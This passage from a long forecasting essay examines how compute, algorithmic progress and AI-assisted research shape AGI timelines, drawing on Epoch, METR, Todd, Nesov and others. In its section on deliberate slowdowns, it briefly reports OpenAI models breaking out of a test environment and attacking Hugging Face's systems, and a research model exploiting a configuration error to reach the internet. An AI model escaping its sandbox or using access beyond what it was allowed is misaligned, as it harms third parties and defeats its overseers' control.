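| METR's 50% time horizon | about 8 times as long | about 20 times as long |

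The last two rows give compute the credit for everything that changed, including better methods, so they overstate what compute would do by itself.

Returns to compute look diminishing on the index, where each gain of 21 points takes ten times as much compute as the last. They look better than proportional on time horizons, which have doubled about 1.3 times for each doubling of compute. Neither scale is the correct one. Epoch chose the numbers on its index by convention and could have published an exponential version that rose steeply, and METR could have published the logarithm of its horizons.

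The forecast depends on the scale used to measure capability. If each index point or each doubling of the time horizon is equally likely to reach AGI, each doubling of compute has about the same chance of success, as Davidson assumes. If each additional hour of horizon is equally likely to reach AGI, the chance per doubling of compute rises steeply as horizons lengthen. The measurements are consistent with both assumptions.

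### Separating compute from time

These trends also can't show whether it is better to measure progress against compute or time, because compute has grown by a steady percentage each year. A gain of 15 index points a year and a gain of 21 points per tenfold increase in compute describe the same data.

Epoch found that the top ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, while the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing at about the same rate, so something else must have contributed. Developers were then beginning to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and the size of the largest run is a poor measure of that work.

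In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, though GPT-5 was clearly more capable. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by putting extra reinforcement learning into a smaller model. The company's total computing power still roughly quadrupled during 2025. A forecaster who counted only final training runs would therefore have seen progress with falling effort, even though effort measured by all of OpenAI's compute was growing rapidly.

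Comparisons between companies at one date, which hold time constant, suggest that compute helps but doesn't guarantee success. xAI had the largest known training run in 2025 and later the largest known data centre. But in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 held the top two places on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. Meta wasn't in the lead either, though it spends far more on data centres than Anthropic earns. These comparisons are rough, since much of that compute isn't used for research.

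Over a longer period, *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) gives compute a larger role. It combines several measures of machine-learning research output into an index and compares the index with a simple economic model, which has no free parameters because its one exponent, 0.2, comes from a different dataset. The paper interprets the results as support for the idea that Moore's law has been the primary driver of AI progress. But it does not establish how much of the world's compute went into AI research, so one of the main inputs is uncertain.

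### How much came from better methods

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a gain of 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year. The ImageNet study that Davidson used implies only about 1.7-fold a year for image recognition.

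Ord uses Epoch's older estimates of threefold algorithmic gains and fourfold growth in training compute each year. Together they make effective compute grow twelvefold a year, with better algorithms supplying about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. That share would be about 30% at the low end of Ho's range and about 55% at the high end. So a forecaster who counts only compute could miss a third to a half of what drives progress.

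Some algorithmic progress depends on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The paper tested important innovations by removing them from small models one at a time and measuring how much worse the models became. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and the paper estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold.

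Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older type of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which almost all language models now use. The transformer saves a modest amount of compute at small scale and an enormous amount at the scale of recent models. If developers had never built large models, most of the 22,000-fold gain would not have existed.

This also qualifies Ord's argument that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given quality by a constant factor but doesn't slow how fast that compute grows as quality rises. He may be right about most recent refinements, and Gundlach and colleagues found little change in scaling for many of the innovations they tested. But the transformer improved scaling, so a future method could too.

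Researchers also need compute to find better methods, because they test ideas by training models. Some forecasters, including Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, therefore treat algorithmic progress as partly a product of growing compute. If they are right, compute accounts for more of the progress in AI than Ord's division suggests, and slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

Better methods can quickly improve a return on compute that looks hopeless. Ord complained that an early version of OpenAI's o3 used huge amounts of compute on a puzzle that a person would solve for less than $5. The puzzle came from a test called ARC-AGI-1, on which raising the model's score from 76% to 88% took 172 times the compute. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. Developers had a strong incentive to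 improve on this test, so its cost has probably fallen more than the cost of AI work in general.

### What researchers think each input contributed

AI researchers have also estimated how much the inputs matter. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 responses from people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Random subsets of respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been if the field had had less of one input.

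| Change to the past | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort over a decade | 25% |
| Half as much funding over a decade | 35% |
| Half as much work on training datasets over a decade | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms over a decade | 50% |
| Hardware costs falling 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

Halving researcher effort would not reduce progress if only time mattered, and would reduce it by 50% if progress were proportional to effort. The median answer of 25% is halfway between, and it fits the per-doubling assumption fairly well. If cumulative effort would have grown tenfold in the decade, or 3.3 doublings, halving the effort during that decade would leave 2.5 doublings, or 26% less progress. The median answer also fits substantial duplication of work, with λ at about 0.4.

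The hardware answer is harder to compare with the others because respondents were asked to imagine a larger cut. If costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, each dollar buys a quarter as much compute by the end. The problem with the algorithms question is that better algorithms are a result of research as well as an input to further progress. The losses add up to 220%, so they can't be separate shares of the credit. The inputs overlap, since funding, for example, pays for both researchers and hardware.

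Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the questions in a 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Cheaper computing again came out as the most important input, and researcher effort and algorithms as the least important. Grace and colleagues thought the answers were similar enough across inputs to count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. In the version published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out that the hardware question was framed differently. They also report that surprisingly many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the questions.

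In an earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), about 51% of participants thought unlimited compute would at least double the rate of progress. The rest expected a smaller effect, so they must have thought that something else, such as ideas or data, was holding AI back. They answered before GPT-3 showed how capable larger models could be, and researchers might well answer differently now.

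Researchers have reported faster progress as inputs grew. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey with 352 respondents, in which 67% said machine learning had advanced faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and 10% said the reverse. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half. These answers are mild evidence against a constant rate of progress per year, although people may remember recent advances better.

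These surveys are weak evidence about the size of each effect, because respondents could not observe a decade with half the researchers and their answers varied widely. But both the surveys and the experiments indicate that inputs matter, and most of the median answers imply that halving an input would have reduced progress by half or less.

### How much input AGI needs

None of this shows how much more compute or research AGI would take. A scaling law can predict the loss of a larger model, but nobody knows what loss corresponds to AGI, or whether any does. Time horizons are measured mainly on software tasks with clear success criteria, so a model could complete month-long programming projects and still be unable to do many other jobs.

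The index has no score for AGI either, and the past trend is equally compatible with a score of 200 or 300. If the top score rises 15 points a year from Astra's 167 and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the leading model would reach 200 in about two years, with about 35 times as much compute. Reaching 300 would take almost nine years and more than a million times as much compute.

The inputs needed for AGI could also fall suddenly. Ord points out that people become generally intelligent without reading an entire internet of text, which means much more efficient ways of learning must be possible. If someone discovered one, developers could immediately use it in all the data centres they had built for today's methods.

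## What forecasts say if the growth of inputs slows

AI progress will probably keep depending on growth in compute unless someone finds a much more efficient way for AI to learn. Several forecasters expect compute growth to slow around 2030. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later AI would reach particular time horizons if that happened.

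### A forecast that ties time horizons to compute

Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A·C)

The second is Jones's equation with experimental compute, E, in place of researchers:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here β measures how quickly better methods get harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress in two ways, because training runs grow more slowly and researchers have less compute for finding better methods.

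If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, the equations combine into one:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. It could have changed as models grew. But METR's time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at fairly steady exponential rates until 2025, which in this model requires a constant γ. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

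To check this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used almost the same methods for every model but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line with the same slope in both families.

Most of the time horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. The Llama models were also tested directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than in METR's usual tests. One shared slope fitted all 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit) after allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks.

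The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

The estimate of γ is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged methods multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. In practice, time horizons have grown about 20-fold for each tenfold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs. Most of that growth must have come from better methods and from other changes that accompanied the larger runs.

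Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press. In that projection, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. AI would then be able to do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose time horizons double every seven months until 2028 and every fourteen months afterwards. A milestone one doubling away in 2028 would arrive seven months late, and a milestone six doublings away would arrive three and a half years late.

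Whitfill and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The evidence comes from only two model families, and the flattening at the top could mean that returns to compute are falling. If they are, a slowdown would delay AI's ability to complete one-week tasks by seven years instead of two. The main model also leaves out human researchers, but adding them makes little difference. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The largest caveat is that the model assumes AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute.

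The paper's seven-month doubling time is also out of date. Time horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024, even though growth in the largest training runs has not sped up. This counts against a fixed ratio between the two growth rates.

Faster progress before the slowdown would shrink some of the predicted delays. In spring 2026, METR estimated that the best model had a time horizon of 16 hours or more. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will pass a working month, about 170 hours, in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best models had a horizon of about three hours at 80% reliability in September 2026, so that horizon would reach a working month in the second half of 2028. The slowdown would then mainly delay year-long tasks. But METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons this long, so the calculation is rough.

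### When growth is likely to slow

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) first considers money as a limit. He estimates that the computing power of the largest training system grows 3.55-fold a year. Better chips account for about 1.4-fold of this, and higher spending accounts for the rest. A leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same pace, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

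Nesov thought the 2028 figure was borderline plausible and the 2030 figure unachievable unless AI had become an enormous commercial success. Once spending stops rising, training compute grows only as chips improve, by 1.4-fold a year. By his figures, training compute grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another increase of that size from better chips alone would take 22 more years.

Revenue growth since then makes the financial limit look less tight. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of the leading AI developers at about $100 billion a year. It grew threefold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown even faster in 2026. A $140 billion system also no longer looks extravagant, since companies worldwide are approaching $1 trillion a year in AI capital spending.

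Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, thinks chips are a harder limit than money. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and for years it could make more of them by making fewer chips for phones. AI chips now take up about half of its most advanced capacity. If that share doubles again, further growth will require new factories, which depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

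In spring 2025, Patel put AI's share of that capacity at only about 5%. The two figures may be based on different definitions, but they suggest that AI has used up much of this one-off gain very quickly.

Todd thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure, even though Nesov started from money rather than chip production. Todd expects that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically.

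Electricity could also limit growth. Even if chip sales stay at their current level, Todd estimates that AI will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase would take 40% or more, which would require many new power plants. However, electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the usual price.

The supply of text is also limited. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more training data. Nesov calculates that a very large model of this kind in 2028 would ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets developers had disclosed when he wrote contained about 40 trillion. Developers can reuse text about five times with little loss, but that would still leave them far short.

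Todd thinks reinforcement learning largely solves this problem, because models can generate millions of solutions and developers can keep the correct ones. This works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning has also used up the one-off gain from taking a growing share of training compute. It now uses most of that compute, so it can grow only about as fast as the total.

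OpenAI's plans are consistent with a slowdown after 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity. If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and reaches 30 at the end of 2030, its power capacity will grow about 36% a year, after roughly tripling in each of 2024 and 2025. Better chips would make computing power grow faster than power capacity, and OpenAI could still sign more contracts.

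Todd says that the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, also expects compute growth to slow gradually, and that an Epoch AI model based on lengthening lead times projects the same. If Ord is right that returns to compute are poor, progress would then slow sharply.

A commenter on Nesov's article expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress won't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the compute they already have.

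None of these forecasters expects growth to stop. If cumulative compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it doubles about 0.6 times a year instead of 1.6. If each doubling has a 20% chance of success, the yearly chance would fall from about 30% to about 12%.

### Slowing down by choice

Developers can also slow down deliberately, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it improved its safeguards. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for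 two weeks* (2026).

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped throughout, the dates in its forecasts would be less than a month later. The company could make up some of the delay because suppliers kept building chips and data centres while training was paused.

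A longer pause would matter more, and a calendar rate would handle it badly because a year in which developers had agreed to stop training would still count as a full trial. An effort-based rate would count very little of that year, but the chance of AGI would rise again when training resumed.

Voters and governments may also slow AI without trying to stop research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

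### AI systems as researchers

The main argument against a slowdown is that AI systems could do more of the research themselves, an exception Shulman allowed for. Developers can run many copies of a model at once.

AI companies reported several measurements of this in 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues collect:

- Anthropic's technical staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive.
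- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Claude models from 2025 had done so 50% of the time.
- OpenAI said the share of its research compute that went to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

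These figures probably overstate how much faster research has become. The fourfold estimate comes from employees judging their own productivity, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code are an even weaker measure, since AI makes it easy to write more code than a task needs.

Programming is also only part of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times as fast, the researcher gets less than twice as much done.

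The growth in OpenAI's use of coding models shows how much the company now values them, but that use can't keep growing at the same pace for long. If the models already use more than 1% of research compute, their share cannot grow 100-fold again.

OpenAI aimed to build an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and says its best internal model can now do an intern's work. Its next target is a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that target, AI would take over research about when compute growth is due to slow.

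### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute. Their answer depends on the product of three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** This is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% increase in research effort. They estimate it at 1, because both have recently tripled each year. In Jones's terms it is λ/(1 − φ), which was about 5 for computer chips and about a third for the US economy.
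2. **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** They estimate that the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much each extra point on the index increases research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. With the first two estimates, that requires each extra point to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

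Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, the gain is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, each 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Growth in people and compute would therefore produce more than twice as much progress as without the loop. But if that growth halved, the rate of progress would still halve.

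The effect may be getting stronger. According to 80,000 Hours, surveys of Anthropic's staff showed the speedup in coding rising from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. If the index rose at its usual 15 points a year over those months, the speedup grew by about 14% per point, just under the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because this calculation assumes that research speeds up as much as coding does.

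The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite estimates of tenfold and 2.5-fold growth. With the same growth in research effort, the tenfold estimate lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which a 9% gain would exceed, while the 2.5-fold estimate raises it to about 18%. The conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which researchers haven't measured well.

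Looking at one company could also be misleading. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when organisations share improvements, the field can have a self-sustaining loop even if no single organisation does. It also finds that progress can be fast without such a loop, and that research getting harder can end one.

The strongest objection to a self-sustaining loop is that AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Whitfill and colleagues use an extreme version of this objection in their main model, where extra research labour has no effect.

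How far researchers can substitute for compute is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues say that an attempt to estimate it from AI companies' past choices was inconclusive. They suggest that a company could randomly vary the labour and compute it gives its teams and compare the results, though this would be expensive.

Some better methods may also help mainly at larger scales, as the transformer did. Researchers who find such methods could still have to wait for larger data centres to benefit much from them.

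The loop could also stall because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, and AI could reduce it no further.

Revenue could ease the compute limit. If better AI earns more money, developers can buy more chips, and inputs keep growing. This feedback is slower because it depends on building factories and power plants, but revenue has already paid for some of AI's recent growth.

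### Counting the missing abilities

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasting at Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, use the growth of AI's inputs to argue for later dates. They explained their reasoning to Patel in April 2025.

Besiroglu estimated that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since the early 2010s. In that time, AI gained about three major abilities: playing complex games, using language, and the abstract reasoning used in mathematics and programming. That is roughly one every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of compute.

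He then asked how many more abilities AI needs to do any job a person can do remotely. His candidates were staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and fully understanding images, sound and video. But he thought only three or four orders of magnitude of growth were left before AI would take up a sizeable share of world output. Erdil put the arrival of AI that can do all remote work at around 2045, and Besiroglu put it about five years earlier.

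A rough calculation shows why it matters whether progress is measured in years or in orders of magnitude of compute. It assumes that compute grows fivefold a year from April 2025 until 2030, a total of 3.5 orders of magnitude, and then grows 1.4- to 1.56-fold a year. It also assumes that AI gains one ability either every three years or every three orders of magnitude.

| Abilities still missing in 2025 | Date if each takes three years | Date if each takes three orders of magnitude |
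|---|---|---|
| One | 2028 | 2029 |
| Two | 2031 | 2043–2047 |
| Three | 2034 | 2059–2068 |

The row for two missing abilities is close to Erdil's and Besiroglu's forecasts, though these dates aren't theirs. Counting compute instead of years barely changes the date if one ability is missing, but adds more than a decade if two or three are missing, because the period of fast growth ends before developers finish. A forecaster who objects to calendar rates because AI's inputs are growing quickly may therefore end up with a later date.

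The count of past abilities is the weakest part of the argument. Three is a very small sample, and someone could just as reasonably divide the same history into two abilities or ten. Todd instead counts new sources of progress, such as training models to reason, and finds one every year or two. He finds a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, about once a decade.

Patel objected that a new ability may need very little extra compute. Training a model to reason seemed to take about 1% of the compute already used to train it. Besiroglu replied that this took so little compute only because developers had spent years building models that could learn to reason. He said the same task would have looked insurmountable in 2015.

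*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a similar disagreement between Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Barnett thought the ability to act independently could arrive suddenly with more scale, as language ability had. Erdil answered that the earlier breakthroughs had relied on compute growing by nine orders of magnitude in a decade, which may not be possible again.

Forecasters who expect AGI much sooner make similar assumptions about inputs. Todd, for example, expects that by about 2028 developers will be able to train a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. That is as large an increase as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he thinks another improvement of that size could bring AI close to AGI.

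| Forecaster | Expected growth of inputs | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) | Three or four more orders of magnitude of compute before growth becomes very difficult | All remote work around 2045 (Erdil) or 2040 (Besiroglu) |
| Todd (2026) | Fast growth until about 2028, then a slowdown | 40% chance of transformative AI within a few years, and another 30% by 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, as Todd reports it | A gradual slowdown in compute | AI that automates coding around 2027–2030, and beats experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later |

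Todd says his percentages could easily move by 25 points from one day to the next, and that they assume no major pause. The different milestones used in the three forecasts explain only part of the gap between them. All three expect the growth of compute to slow. They disagree mostly about how many abilities AI still lacks and whether AI systems will soon do enough research to make up for the slower growth.

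Besiroglu told Patel he would change his mind if, for example, an AI could download a new video game and finish it without having learned about the game from the internet. Another example was OpenAI earning about $500 billion a year, though he thought $100 billion was fairly likely anyway.

AI has made progress on both since then. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed in 50 hours using only what was on the screen, which is about human level. But the internet is full of guides to Pokémon, so this falls short of Besiroglu's test. The leading developers' combined revenue is about a fifth of the amount he named for OpenAI alone. If it triples each year, it would reach $500 billion in early 2028, about when Todd expects the growth of compute to start slowing.
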